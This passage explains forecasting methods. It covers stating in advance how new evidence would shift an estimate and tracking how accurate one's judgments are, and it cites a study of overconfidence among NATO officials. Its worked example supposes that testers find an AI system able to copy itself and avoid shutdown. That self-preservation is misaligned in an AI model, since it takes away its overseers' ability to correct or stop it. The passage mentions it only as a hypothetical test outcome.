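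Forecasters can also record in advance how new evidence would change their estimates. For example, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.4 percent might give a 10 percent chance that testers will find an AI system able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2028, and promise to raise the estimate to 2 percent if that happens. To be consistent, this person must lower the estimate to about 0.22 percent if it doesn't. Readers can check the reasoning now and see in 2028 whether the forecaster kept the promise, even though the extinction forecast will still be unresolved.

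Decision-makers can also track the accuracy of their own judgments. Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think* analysed more than 60,000 probability judgments by national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, but two minutes of training significantly improved their accuracy.
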